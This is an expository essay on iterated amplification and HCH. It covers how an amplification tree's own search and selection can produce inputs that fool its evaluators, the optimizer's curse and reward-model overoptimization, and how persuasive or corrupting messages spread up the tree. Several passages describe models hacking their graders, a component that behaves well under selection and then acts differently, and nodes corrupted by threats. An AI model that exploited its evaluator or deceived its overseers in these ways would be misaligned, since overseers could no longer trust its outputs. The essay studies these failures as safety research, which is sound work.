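# Adversarial inputs that an amplification tree generates for its own components

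## Amplification trees, and what an attack from the inside means

Iterated amplification is a method for training an AI system to answer questions too hard for a person to answer alone, or even to grade. A person breaks the question into easier ones, gives these to copies of a model, and combines their answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer in one step, and the person repeats the process with the improved model. Paul Christiano developed the idea in blog posts from 2016 onward, and *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) reported experiments with it.

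The method depends on each part, human or model, behaving sensibly on whatever text it reads. People don't always do this, because threats and some bad arguments work on them. An imitator, a model that learns to answer as a human would, will copy these weaknesses. In a large system, most of what a part reads comes from other parts, so the system could produce the harmful text itself, without an outside attacker.

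### How the training works

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, gives a compact notation. H is a human, M is a model, and Amp(M) is the procedure in which H answers a question with access to M. One round of training goes like this:

1. H reads a question Q and writes a subquery Q₁. A copy of M returns the subanswer A₁.
2. H reads A₁, writes Q₂, and carries on in this way for k subqueries. Then H writes the answer A.
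3. M trains on many such pairs (Q, A) until it can predict A from Q alone.
4. The new M replaces the old one, and the round begins again.

Steps 1 and 2 are the amplification. They are slow, but H with several helpers should do at least slightly better than one helper alone, and the method needs only a slight improvement. Step 3 is the distillation, in which a fast model learns to reproduce the slow system's answers.

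If M₀ is the starting model, each round gives Mₙ₊₁ ≈ Amp(Mₙ). M₀ answers at random, so M₁ learns little more than how H answers unaided. M₂ learns how H answers with helpers like M₁, and M₃ learns how H answers when the helpers have helpers too. After n rounds, a single run of the model approximates a tree of humans n layers deep. The relation is approximate because every round introduces copying errors.

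Christiano and colleagues added a second model, H′, which learns to predict H's decisions (what to ask next, how to combine the replies), so that most of the training data needs no human. They tested the scheme on five algorithmic puzzles, with a hard-coded program in H's place. In one puzzle, the model is given a permutation σ of up to 64 elements and must compute where σ sends an element x after k applications. The program splits σ¹⁶(x) into σ⁸(σ⁸(x)), so a model that can compute eighth powers can be used to compute sixteenth powers. The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 decompositions from the program per task, whereas ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of examples.

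A bad argument cannot mislead a hard-coded program, so these results are evidence that the scheme can learn, but not evidence about its security. The paper does mention two difficulties that bear on security. The training questions have to cover the subqueries that come up inside the system as well as the questions that people care about. H′ also has to cope with subanswers whose character keeps changing because M keeps changing. In both cases the system writes text that one of its own parts must handle, and training may not have prepared that part for it.

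### HCH, the idealized limit

If the rounds went on forever and every copy were perfect, the result would be what Christiano calls HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". He first posted the definition in January 2016, and it appears again in Christiano (2018), *Humans Consulting HCH*. In it, a human named Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, without limit. In Hubinger's notation, HCH is a fixed point of the amplification operator: HCH = Amp(HCH). Hubinger notes that training reaches it only with infinite data, model size and training time.

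A commenter under Christiano's post, cousin_it, objected that this equation probably has many solutions, some of them weird. For example, if Hugh answers a question by forwarding it to the machine and copying down the reply, then any reply satisfies the equation. A finite tree does not have this problem, because the humans at the bottom must answer without consulting anyone.

HCH is useful here because it contains no learning errors, so if a message makes one of its nodes misbehave, the weakness is human. A real imitator has the human weaknesses and may have others from its training.

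### A small tree, worked by hand

An amplification tree is any system that answers a question by passing subqueries to copies of a component, which may pass subqueries of their own to further copies. Each copy in the tree is a node. Christiano and colleagues illustrate the idea by comparing two transit system designs. The example here is a similar but smaller question: which of three reactor designs, A, B and C, is safest?

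The root node sends one subquery about each design. Each of the three nodes below it sends subqueries about cooling, containment and operator error. The branch for design B might run as follows.

| Node | Question it reads | Other text it reads | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | Which of A, B and C is safest? | "A: 1 in 4,000. B: 1 in 12,500. C: 1 in 9,000." | "B" |
| Design B | How likely is B to release radiation in forty years? | The three subanswers below | "1 in 12,500" |
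| B, cooling | How likely is a severe cooling failure? | Cooling chapter of the design file | "1 in 500, with perfect operators" |
| B, containment | If cooling fails, how likely is containment to fail too? | Containment chapter | "1 in 50" |
| B, operators | How much do operator mistakes add? | Operating manual | "They double the risk of a cooling failure" |

The node for design B calculates 2 × 1/500 × 1/50 = 1/12,500. The root compares three numbers and never opens a design file, so it could not tell whether a lower node had misread a file.

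If every node above the bottom layer asks b subqueries, and there are d layers below the root, the number of nodes is

N = 1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ = (bᵈ⁺¹ − 1)/(b − 1).

The reactor tree has b = 3 and d = 2, which makes 13 nodes, 9 of them at the bottom. A tree with b = 10 and d = 6 has 1,111,111 nodes. Every node except the root receives one question from above and sends one reply back, so 2(N − 1) messages pass between the nodes in a tree of N nodes. That is 24 messages in the reactor tree and more than two million in the larger one. In the reactor tree, text from outside enters only in the question at the root and the documents at the bottom.

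A single faulty node can make the final answer wrong. Christiano (2016) gives an extreme case in *Handling adversarial errors*. A learner says whether the number of primes between 1 and 8000 is even or odd. To check its answer, one asks it the same question about each half of the range, tests the answers for consistency, picks one half at random and repeats, until the learner makes a claim about a single number that a person can verify. Suppose the learner wrongly believes that 1 is prime and is right about everything else. Then it gives the wrong answer for every range that includes 1, including the full range, but all its answers are consistent. The random check reaches 1 only once in 8000 runs on average. Christiano's diagnosis was that all the "action" may be in a very small part of the tree that feedback rarely reaches.

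### Bad inputs, and how hard they are to find

A bad input is an input on which a component behaves unacceptably, whatever produced it. This differs from ordinary unreliability, which repetition can reduce. If a node gives a wrong answer one time in ten, at random, taking the majority answer of five independent copies lowers the error rate to 0.9%. But if the node reads a bad input on which it is wrong nine times in ten, the majority of five copies is wrong 99% of the time. Repetition makes a node more reliable only on inputs where it is right more than half the time.

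The obvious way to measure a component's security is to count its bad inputs as a share of all possible inputs. Christiano preferred another measure, which he set out in 2016 in an exchange with Wei Dai, a persistent questioner of the scheme, under the post *control and security*: how difficult is it to find a bad input? The property he wanted to maintain was that the component behaves acceptably, with high probability, on any distribution of inputs that is easy enough to sample from. Written out, a component A is secure up to effort t if, for every procedure S that produces inputs at a cost of at most t,

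Pr[A misbehaves on x, where x comes from S] ≤ ε

for some small ε.

Common bad inputs are always easy to find, but rare ones can be easy to find too. If a share δ of all inputs is bad, someone who tries inputs at random will hit a bad one after about 1/δ attempts. Suppose one node fails on any message containing a particular nonsense string of twelve letters, and another fails on any message with a certain flattering appeal to its own expertise. Both kinds of message are a vanishingly small share of all possible strings. Guessing the nonsense string could take about 10¹⁷ attempts, while anyone who sets out to write persuasive messages will come across the flattering appeal within an afternoon.

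The measure leaves open how much effort to guard against. In the same exchange, Wei Dai hoped that AI control would not require robustness to adversarial inputs. He knew of two ways to secure a computer system, which were to prove it secure or to find the holes before the adversary does. The second fails when the adversary is even slightly smarter than the defenders, and he did not see how to define an adversary "no smarter than the best AI one could build" precisely enough for a proof. Christiano said that he would be content with security against adversaries of roughly that strength, and that he had a plausible approach but no solution.

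When bad inputs come from inside the tree, the security its components need depends on how hard the tree searches. A harder search requires components whose bad inputs are harder to find, so security that is enough now may not be enough after the next round of training. Unlike an outside attacker's effort, though, the tree's search effort is set by its designers. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, similarly observes that a main system is more likely to exploit a helper model when it has both the incentive and the ability to do so, and that in iterated amplification it might be possible to control the optimization pressure to avoid adversarial inputs.

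### Three routes for the same sentence

Suppose that when H, the human in the reactor tree, reads "An independent board has already reviewed this figure, and further checking would only introduce errors," H passes the figure on without checking it, however absurd it is. That sentence is a bad input for H and for any good imitator of H. It could reach the node for design B in three ways.

In the case of an outside attacker, the company that sells design B writes the sentence into the containment chapter for whoever will evaluate it to read. The bottom node quotes the sentence in its subanswer.

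*Chance.* The chapter is honest and mentions a review board in passing. The bottom node happens to use this wording when it summarises the chapter. This may be very unlikely for any single node, but large trees have many nodes. If each node independently has a one-in-a-million chance of reading such a sentence, the tree with 1,111,111 nodes has about a two-in-three chance of containing at least one case.

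An attack can also come from the system's own selection. Suppose the task changes from comparing three designs to finding the best one. The tree runs a proposal search, in which it drafts ten thousand designs, each with a written safety case, and keeps the draft that an evaluator node scores highest. The drafts vary in wording for innocent reasons, and about one in a thousand contains the sentence. The evaluator does not check the figures in those drafts, so it gives extremely high scores to the ones whose figures are absurdly good. The winning draft will very probably contain the sentence, although no node tried to deceive another.

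The sentence in the last case also arose by chance, but selection put it in the draft that the tree acts on nearly every time, compared with once in a thousand for a draft picked at random. We can test for this effect by having the tree keep a random draft instead of the highest-scoring one and checking whether the bad input still gets through as often. If the rate falls sharply, the input was an internally generated adversarial input, meaning a bad input that the system's own search or selection made more likely to reach a component. The seller's planted sentence would pass through the reactor tree just as often after this change.

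Real cases can be mixtures. An outsider might plant a sentence in one draft out of ten thousand and rely on the scoring to rank that draft first. A commenter on *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, a forum post about AI systems that create the pressure they need protection from, argued that a "random" failure can turn into adversarial optimization and then be hard to correct. The commenter concluded that such systems need very low failure rates even when nothing is working against them at the start.

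A component that misbehaves on purpose is a separate problem. Christiano raised it in February 2016, with the example of a model that does well in training because it has something like a survival instinct, then acts differently once the selection pressure lifts. He called such scenarios somewhat outlandish, but they gave him a reason to think that errors could come at the worst possible moment even without an attacker. The fault in such cases lies in the component's aims, and an ordinary input can trigger it, whereas every node in the reactor example is trying to help.

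By October 2016 Christiano had applied the worry directly to search: aggressive optimization for a human's approval would probably find the inputs where human judgment is unreasonable. As a remedy he proposed security amplification, which turns a policy into one whose bad inputs are much harder to find. Wei Dai pressed him on the subject in many later threads. In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, stated the objection bluntly. He wrote that if something were trained to win the approval of people of IQ 90 who each work for one day, and it was much smarter than they are, he would by default expect it to hack them, since people are not secure systems. Christiano agreed that well-meaning parts can together carry out harmful optimization, and that amplification works only if it can add capability without causing this. He thought it could, and he attributed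 the disagreement to different views of how far cognitive work can be broken into pieces.

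## Why searching over many proposals finds the evaluator's mistakes

Some skills cannot be divided into steps that a person could hand to helpers. A mathematician may work on a problem for months and then suddenly see the answer without knowing how it came. A good translator often chooses a phrase by ear. In his 2018 post *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. One commenter asked how a tree could reproduce creative insight when people cannot observe the search their own brains carry out. Christiano agreed that translation was a case of the same problem.

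In the comments under *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky's critique of the same year, Christiano suggested a substitute for creative insight. A tree could search over proposals, as in the reactor example, and draw its candidates from a model of the proposals that people tend to make. Such a search suits tasks where people can recognise a good answer but cannot say how to find one. It does not recover what a translator has absorbed over years of reading, and Christiano accepted that a tree would have to relearn such knowledge from data.

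He also warned that such a powerful optimization might find an attack on the process that evaluates the solutions. He answered that this process can be much larger than the search, so the question is whether amplification can build a secure enough evaluator.

A tree can also end up searching without anyone designing it to. A commenter on the prize post, eric_langlois, thought this easy and tempting. For each action, a person at a node asks what it would lead to and how good that outcome is. This is a search, and it fails if the person misjudges some of the outcomes.

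### The argument in five claims

Written out, the worry is this:

1. For some tasks, a tree has to choose among many proposals because it cannot construct a good one step by step.
2. The evaluator overrates some proposals, and the source of proposals can produce them.
3. Keeping the highest score favours overrated proposals.
4. With enough proposals, a badly overrated one turns up and wins.
5. Making the evaluator larger does not remove the problem.

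How often a tree needs to search depends on how much work people can split up. Christiano was optimistic about this and could not see why 100,000 scientists working for a week each, one after another, would fail to match one scientist working for a year on a problem like brain uploading. If he is right, fewer tasks need search than the stories about insight suggest. But in a separate exchange with Wei Dai, he called searching over many actions for the highest-rated one "a pretty good algorithm" and thought a system must be able to use it to be competitive.

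Evaluators make mistakes, but a search may not find them, because that depends on where its proposals come from. A program that enumerates every possible string will eventually produce every message that would fool a human reader, whereas a model that imitates honest engineers will produce only the misleading safety cases that honest engineers might write by accident. Some of the worst messages may be so unlike anything an engineer would write that no realistic number of samples would include one.

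### How selection inflates error

Suppose each proposal has a true value V, and the evaluator gives it the score S = V + E, where E is the evaluator's error. Even if the errors average zero over all proposals, the proposal with the highest score will have a positive error on average, because a proposal can score highest by being good or by being overrated, and usually it is some of both. Smith and Winkler (2006) called this the optimizer's curse.

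*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) applies the idea to AI systems that generate changes to themselves and keep the one with the best measured result. When values and errors are normally distributed, the average overstatement for the best of n candidates is

E[S − V for the winner] = (1 − h²) · σ · κₙ.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences in value, and κₙ is the average maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. If V and E are both standard normal, then h² = 1/2 and σ = √2 ≈ 1.41. For n = 10,000, κₙ is about 3.85, so the winning proposal scores about 5.45 on average, and half of that is error.

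An acceptance test can produce the same bias with a single candidate. The paper gives the example of a change whose true effect is −e, measured with unbiased normal noise of standard deviation e. A system that accepts the change only when it measures as an improvement will accept it about 16% of the time, and in those cases the measurement overstates the effect by about 1.53e on average. The accepted change then looks, on average, like a gain of about half of e, although it is a loss of e.

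So selection does favour overrated proposals. In the normal case, this mostly means that the winner is worse than its score suggests. Half of the winning score is still true value, so a wider search keeps finding better proposals. The winner's true value averages 1.77 at n = 100 and 3.44 at n = 1,000,000. Smith and Winkler propose discounting high estimates, using prior knowledge of how values and errors are distributed. In this example the right discount is one half. It corrects what people expect from the winner but does not change which proposal wins, because every score shrinks in the same proportion.

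### How far best-of-n selection moves the output

Best-of-n selection draws n proposals independently and keeps the one with the highest score. A standard measure of its strength is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the distribution of winners and the distribution of single random proposals. This is the average, over winners, of the natural logarithm of the factor by which selection changed each winner's probability, and it is measured in nats.

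To calculate it, let u be the share of all possible proposals that score lower than a given one. For a single random proposal, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n, u has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 proposals must all score lower. Under that density the average of ln u is −1/n, so

KL = ln n + (n − 1) · (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula assumes that ties are negligible. It gives 1.4 nats for n = 10, 8.2 for n = 10,000 and 12.8 for n = 1,000,000. Increasing n from 10,000 to 1,000,000 adds only 4.6 nats, so a small number of nats can represent a very large search.

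The density n·uⁿ⁻¹ is never greater than n, so best-of-n selection makes no proposal more than n times as likely as it was before. If a share δ of proposals would fool the evaluator, the chance that selection picks one of them is at most nδ. Quantilization, a method of limiting search, relies on a similar bound.

But n may be larger than it looks. Christiano compared amplification to AlphaZero, a program that plays board games. AlphaZero searches a small part of the tree of possible moves, trains a model to imitate the result, then uses that model in the next search, which in effect lets it look further ahead. Selection compounds in such a loop. If a model learns to imitate perfectly the best of 100 proposals, then the best of 100 of its own proposals is as strongly selected as the best of 10,000 from the original model. A third round raises the equivalent number to a million. Real models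 imitate imperfectly, and in iterated amplification the evaluator is supposed to improve between rounds. Still, someone who counts only the proposals in one round could greatly underestimate the selection behind them.

### Rare proposals that fool the evaluator

Whether a wide search merely disappoints or does harm depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur. A normal distribution has a light tail, so very large errors are so rare that a proposal with an extreme score almost always owes part of that score to real value.

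When the error E has a heavy tail, an extreme score mostly reflects a large error rather than a high true value. If V is still standard normal, but E is always at least 1 and exceeds x with probability 1/x³, the largest error among a million proposals is around 100, and the second largest is typically many points smaller. True values vary by only a few points, so they have almost no influence on which proposal wins. The winner's true value averages about 0.04, compared with 0 for a random proposal. A modest search would have found a better proposal, so past a certain point, more searching loses the earlier gains.

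Thomas Kwa and co-authors (2024) studied the same contrast in AI models trained against a learned reward, with a KL penalty that keeps them close to their starting point. If the reward's error has a light tail, loosening the penalty lets the true value rise without limit. If it has a heavy tail, some policies can reach arbitrarily high reward with no more true value than the starting model. They called this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize for it. The existing reward models they tested were consistent with light-tailed error. This is some evidence against the heavy-tailed case, but a human's errors in judging persuasive text may have a different tail.

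These theorems describe what happens in the limit, but a finite search can fail with an evaluator whose errors are bounded. The following illustration uses made-up distributions. Value and error are both standard normal, except that one proposal in a million scores +10 by fooling the evaluator. The last two columns give the winner's average true value under two assumptions about the true value of the proposals that fool the evaluator.

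| Proposals (n) | Best ordinary score | True value of that proposal | Chance that a fooling proposal appears | Winner's true value, if fooling proposals are worth 0 | Winner's true value, if they are worth −100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.01% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.1% | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 1% | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 100,000 | 6.2 | 3.1 | 9.5% | 2.8 | −6.7 |
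| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 63% | 1.3 | −62 |

The chance in the fourth column is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ. A fooling proposal wins whenever it appears, because the best ordinary score is near 6.9 even among a million proposals. If fooling proposals are merely worthless, the best of the five search sizes in the table is 100,000. If they are very harmful, the best size is 1,000, at which a fooling proposal would turn up once in a thousand searches. Someone who tested this tree a few hundred times at that size would probably see nothing wrong.

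In this illustration, a designer could solve the problem by rejecting every score above 8, because every fooling proposal scores +10 and an ordinary proposal reaches that score less than once in a trillion draws. In a real search, the designer is unlikely to know the exact distribution of ordinary scores, and fooling proposals are unlikely to all get the same conspicuous score. An unusually good design and an unusually misleading one may both score 7.

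### What experiments on learned judges have found

Researchers study this effect, called reward-model overoptimization, by using a "gold" model in place of people to represent the true preference. They train a "proxy" model to predict which outputs the gold model scores higher, then optimize against the proxy and track the gold score.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton established the method in 2022. They found that the gold score first rises in proportion to √K, where K is the KL divergence from the starting model, and then declines. For best-of-n selection, they fitted the curve R = d(α − βd), with d = √K. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, adds that retraining the proxy on fresh feedback slows the decline, with smaller gains each time. The survey also reports a proof that a rise followed by a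 fall is inevitable for a broad class of best-of-n methods. That result cannot hold for every kind of error, because the winner's true value never falls in the purely normal case above.

How much search an evaluator can support seems to depend on how much it has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that the gain in true reward is at most

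σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))),

where σ is the spread of true rewards, M is the number of comparisons in the proxy's training data, and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. A search over a million proposals has K = 12.8, so the bound allows a gain of about 5.1σ, close to the 4.86σ that a perfect evaluator would achieve. But if pM is 10,000, the bound stops rising at about 4.4σ, once n passes roughly 54,000. A wider search cannot add anything, because the data do not contain enough information to pick out the better proposals.

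They tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For each of 1,000 prompts, they sampled 600 responses and formed 300 pairs, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons. The predicted form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results, both for best-of-n selection and for another way of optimizing against the proxy. However, the theory models errors as the result of too little data and does not model proposals that exploit a fixed weakness. The formula puts an upper limit on what search can gain but gives little information about how much it can lose.

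An evaluator's average accuracy is a poor guide to how reliable it will be under search. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied judges that compare short stories. The researchers trained a gold judge with 32 billion parameters on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, and it agreed with readers' votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They trained smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on the gold judge's choices. Some of these wrote out their reasoning before choosing a story, and others chose immediately. The researchers then used each judge to train a story-writing model. At every step, the model wrote pairs of stories, the judge picked one from each pair, and training moved the model toward the winners.

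At every size, the judges that reasoned were more accurate on a fixed set of human-written stories than those that answered at once. Training raised the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge's accuracy from 60.0% to 83.2%. But the judges that answered at once produced better writers in seven of eight matched comparisons. With the trained 4-billion reasoning judge, the writer's gold rating (on an Elo scale, as in chess) rose to 803, then fell to 501 by the end of the run. With an untrained judge of the same type, which was much less accurate, the writer ended at 542. With the matching judge that answered at once, the writer peaked at 961.

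The comparison has several weaknesses. The two kinds of judge differed in training method as well as in whether they reasoned. The gold judge is also a model that may have odd preferences about machine-written stories, and a smaller check with a different judge was inconclusive. The experiment also changed the writer's weights, whereas a proposal search leaves the source of proposals unchanged. But the main lesson still applies to proposal search. Accuracy on a fixed set of examples measures how often a judge is wrong, but under optimization it also matters which mistakes the judge makes and whether the search can find them.

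*Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested judges on picking a verified piece of work by a research agent from a group that also held four to seven flawed alternatives. The judges were less accurate at this than at comparing the verified work with one alternative at a time, and the drop was largest when they had to follow long records of how the agents had worked. Part of such a drop comes from the number of comparisons alone. A judge that is right on 90% of pairs, with independent errors, would rank the verified work above all four alternatives 66% of the time, and above all seven 48% of the time. An evaluator in a proposal search also has to choose among many candidates, so tests on single pairs will make it look more reliable than it is.

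### Whether a larger evaluator is the answer

Christiano proposed to address the danger by putting more effort into evaluation than into search. In the illustration, the share of proposals that fool the evaluator would have to fall from one in a million to one in a hundred million for a search over a million proposals to have only a 1% risk of finding one.

Repeating the evaluation does not solve this problem, just as a majority vote could not protect a node from a bad input. Suppose nine copies of the evaluator score each proposal and the tree averages their scores. If their ordinary errors are independent, averaging improves the choice among a million ordinary proposals, raising the true value of the highest-scoring one from 3.4 to about 4.6. But the highest ordinary score drops from 6.9 to 5.1 while the fooling proposals still score +10, so the fooling proposals win by a wider margin.

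A larger evaluator could do better by running different checks. In the reactor tree, one node could read the safety case while another recalculated the failure rates from the engineering data. If the second check catches ninety-nine in every hundred of the proposals that fool the first, the evaluator reaches the required rate of one in a hundred million. That requires the two checks to have different weaknesses, but in an amplification tree both come from copies of the same component, so a proposal that fools one may well fool the other. Raychev and colleagues found that larger judges generally trained better writers, even when the judge was already larger than the writer. This gives Christiano's reply some support, but those judges were larger single models, and the experiment did not test whether a tree of small evaluations gains in the same way.

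The search also takes a lot of computation. If each of a million proposals goes to an evaluator with a million nodes, the tree makes a trillion calls. A commenter under *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* objected that brute-force search gives up on speed. Christiano replied that the full tree is hypothetical. In training, only a few nodes run at any time, and the distilled model approximates the rest. That makes the computation manageable, but most of the evaluation then comes from a model's approximation of the large evaluator, including any errors the model has learned.

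A good evaluator may have to search too, for example to look for hidden flaws in a proposal. That inner search could find mistakes in its own evaluator, which threatens a regress. Christiano answered with an argument by induction. To check whether a candidate is doing something harmful, the evaluator needs only the easier searches that the candidate itself would have to carry out to do the harm. Each evaluator therefore relies on smaller searches than the one it judges, until the searches are so small that a person can judge the results safely. The argument is coherent, but nobody has shown that finding an attack's flaws is always easier than finding the attack, or that a person can judge even the smallest search securely, and the argument needs both. The same commenter thought that the scheme was passing the hard part of alignment to the strategy for combining many small computations. Christiano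 agreed that he had only reduced finding a good solution to securely evaluating one.

People disagree about how quickly more evaluation helps. In a later forum discussion about AI-written research proposals, one commenter gave rough estimates. Of all texts of a certain length, perhaps 2¹⁰⁰ are correct solutions, while 2³⁰⁰ would look promising in a quick check during training. If an expert thought about each text for a month, the number that looked promising might fall to 2²⁰⁰, and after five years it might fall to 2¹⁵⁰. By these estimates, false solutions would still outnumber correct ones by about 2⁵⁰ to one after five years of review, so a system that picked a random promising text would almost certainly pick a false one.

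Another participant replied that the same count applies to human authors, yet their promising work is often sound. This participant thought that short evaluations are easier to fool than to satisfy, but that doing good work soon becomes easier when evaluations are long and critics are well informed. The first commenter had already given part of the explanation, which is that people trying to find the truth explore only a tiny and unusually honest part of the space. If that is right, safety depends as much on the source of the proposals as on the evaluator.

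### Choosing which proposals to consider

Christiano told Wei Dai that iterated amplification performs optimization in any case, so it needs secure components whatever training method it uses. Wei Dai answered that some kinds of optimization are safer than others. A person deliberating inside the tree, or a model that imitates one, knows about the particular situation and can decide how many candidates to test and avoid generating the kind that might trigger a flaw in the evaluation. A blind search, such as training against a reward, applies the same limits to every situation, and its designers fixed those limits in advance.

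Deliberation can lower both n and δ. An engineer looking for a better cooling system will think of perhaps a dozen designs and will not consider a hypnotic safety case. The commenter who worried about speed similarly argued that heuristic search can make dangerous solutions less likely to come up. But creative insight entered the discussion because people cannot explain how they find good candidates. A tree that replaces insight with mass sampling loses the guidance that kept the person's own search small and mostly harmless. The person must also recognise which candidates might be dangerous without being affected by thinking about them.

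Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, took a stronger position in two 2022 essays, the first written with Garrett Baker. He argued against any design in which one part proposes plans in order to get a high rating and another part, the grader, rates them. In his example, a mother wants her child to work hard at school. One version of the child cares about working hard, while another cares only about finding plans that his mother would rate as hard work. At first they behave alike. As the second child gets cleverer, he notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and unconsciously gives higher ratings to plans that involve the teacher. Later he finds a strange sequence of actions that she would rate at ten million. Because he wants only a high rating, he has no reason to reject it.

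Turner concluded that such a system spends effort attacking its own grader and more effort defending it, and that designers should avoid the arrangement. His personal estimates were about 95% that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent proposer, and about 90% that this holds even if the grader is reasonably smarter. These estimates contradict Christiano's hope. Turner's list of designs to abandon includes amplification in which the trained agent's ultimate goal is a high rating from the amplified overseer.

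Not every proposal search fits that description. Turner says he does not object to all uses of ratings. In his example, a man who thinks of five ways to spend a day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is not trying to exploit his own sense of fun. The nodes that draft designs in the reactor tree are likewise trying to produce good designs rather than high scores, so his argument about motives does not apply to them. His objection to choosing the highest-rated plan out of all possible plans is more relevant, because that kind of search reaches the grader's worst mistakes whatever the proposers want. A tree that compares five honest drafts is far from such a search, but comparing a million would bring it much closer. How close depends on the share of drafts that would fool the evaluator, which nobody has measured for a human evaluator.

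## How persuasive or corrupting messages can spread through the tree

Even a tree that never compares proposals selects among messages, because every node above the bottom layer reads several subanswers and includes only part of them in its reply. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in a 2022 forum discussion of HCH that this selection can favour messages for the wrong reasons. In his example, a node deep in the tree ignores its task and replies that "the top-level question asker urgently needs to know X!", followed by an argument. If readers feel they should pass the argument on, it can reach the root.

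Wentworth used the term memetic fitness for how readily people pass a message on, which need not depend on whether the message is true. A very large tree will generate many messages. When several reach one node, the person there chooses which to forward, and the next person up chooses again. This is a selection effect, like the optimizer's curse. Wentworth thought that the final answer might therefore contain an extremely persuasive message, selected from an exponentially large number of candidates, even if everyone in the tree had good intentions.

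A careful person could easily help spread such a message. In the reactor tree, suppose the node that studies operator mistakes replies, "Whoever is choosing a reactor must see this first," and argues at length that all three design files are forgeries. Its parent, the node for design B, needed only a number. But the parent might forward the warning because it cannot check the other files, the warning would matter enormously if true, forwarding it takes one sentence, and the root seems better placed to judge. In a deeper tree, every node on the way up could reason like this, and the warning could reach the root without anyone having checked it.

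William Saunders, in his 2018 explanation of Christiano's scheme, described a more active kind of spread, in which a bad input changes what a node is trying to do and that node can then try to corrupt others. The input might be a misleading philosophical argument or a blackmail threat. Saunders took Christiano to believe that nodes free to read any text would probably become misaligned after enough rounds of amplification.

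A corrupted node writes subqueries as well as replies, so corruption can travel down the tree as well as up. In a strict tree, the nodes below it send their replies only to it, so corrupting them adds little to the harm it could do alone. To affect the root, it still needs its parent to accept a corrupted reply. Downward spread matters more if nodes share a memory, or if the designers train the next model on answers from every part of the tree. In the second case, every node in the next tree would be a copy of a model trained on the corrupted answers.

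### A simple model of the spread

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose each node above the bottom layer has b children. Each child carries a certain message with probability x, and a child that carries it passes it up to the parent with probability s. A given child then fails to pass the message up with probability 1 − s·x. If the children are independent, the parent carries the message with probability

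x′ = 1 − (1 − s·x)ᵇ.

When x is small, this is approximately b·s·x, so each level multiplies the probability by about b·s. The message becomes more common toward the top when b·s is greater than 1, and dies out when it is less than 1. The table shows what happens when b = 10 and one bottom node in a million starts with the message.

| Levels above the bottom | s = 0.05 | s = 0.15 | s = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
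| 6 | 1 in 64 million | 1 in 88,000 | 1 in 1,400 |
| 12 | 1 in 4 billion | 1 in 7,700 | 38% |
| 13 | 1 in 8 billion | 1 in 5,100 | 71% |

At s = 0.3, parents ignore the message most of the time, so a message that starts at one bottom node has about a one-in-two-million chance of getting through twelve levels to the root. But a tree with twelve levels below the root has a trillion bottom nodes, and about a million of them start with the message. Each extra level makes any single copy less likely to reach the root, but adds more than enough new starting points to compensate.

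In the model, repeated forwarding also selects strongly between messages. After twelve levels, the message with s = 0.3 is about 3,000 times as likely to arrive as the one with s = 0.15, although both were equally common at the bottom. Whether a message is true matters only if it changes s. If people forward true messages twice as often as false ones, the same arithmetic strongly favours the truth. The dangerous messages are those that people cannot check and like to forward for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as urgency.

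Using one value of s for all messages would hide this danger. Suppose parents pick up most messages 5% of the time, but pick up one kind in a thousand 90% of the time. The average is about 5%, well below the 10% threshold, but that one kind multiplies by about nine at each level. Even if it starts at one bottom node in a billion, it appears in about 97% of replies ten levels up.

Independence is a doubtful assumption for a tree made of copies, because copies share their weaknesses. In the extreme case, there is a 30% chance that every node would forward a given message and a 70% chance that none would. A tree with six levels below the root then delivers the message about 19% of the time, compared with 0.07% in the independent model. A tree with twelve levels delivers it 30% of the time, compared with 38% in the table. So the independent model can badly understate the risk in a shallow tree.

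The model also assumes that a parent treats each child's message separately. A parent who gets the same warning from four children may take it as confirmation, even if all four copied the same mistake from one document. Another parent might be suspicious if four nodes with unrelated tasks all try to send the root the same message.

### Whether copies of one person would have this problem

Wei Dai objected that Wentworth was applying intuitions about human institutions to HCH without explaining why they should carry over. Copies of one person share the same interests and values, while those of real employees differ even when most of them are consciously trying to help. Employees are also expensive, so institutions have to economise on coordination, but a tree can easily add coordinators. Wei Dai pointed to economic theories of why firms exist and where markets fail, which assume that people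 want different things. Without that assumption, most of the inefficiencies in the models would disappear.

Wentworth replied that people with a common goal still lack information about each other's work. Prices help a team learn how much a resource is worth elsewhere, which is useful even if nobody is selfish. He had worked at startups of about twenty people that had plenty of coordination problems even though hardly anyone tried to claim undue credit. He also thought some distortions are reflexes, which copies of a person would share. People tend to conceal evidence against their own answers. An answer without its counterevidence looks stronger, so parents are more likely to pass it on.

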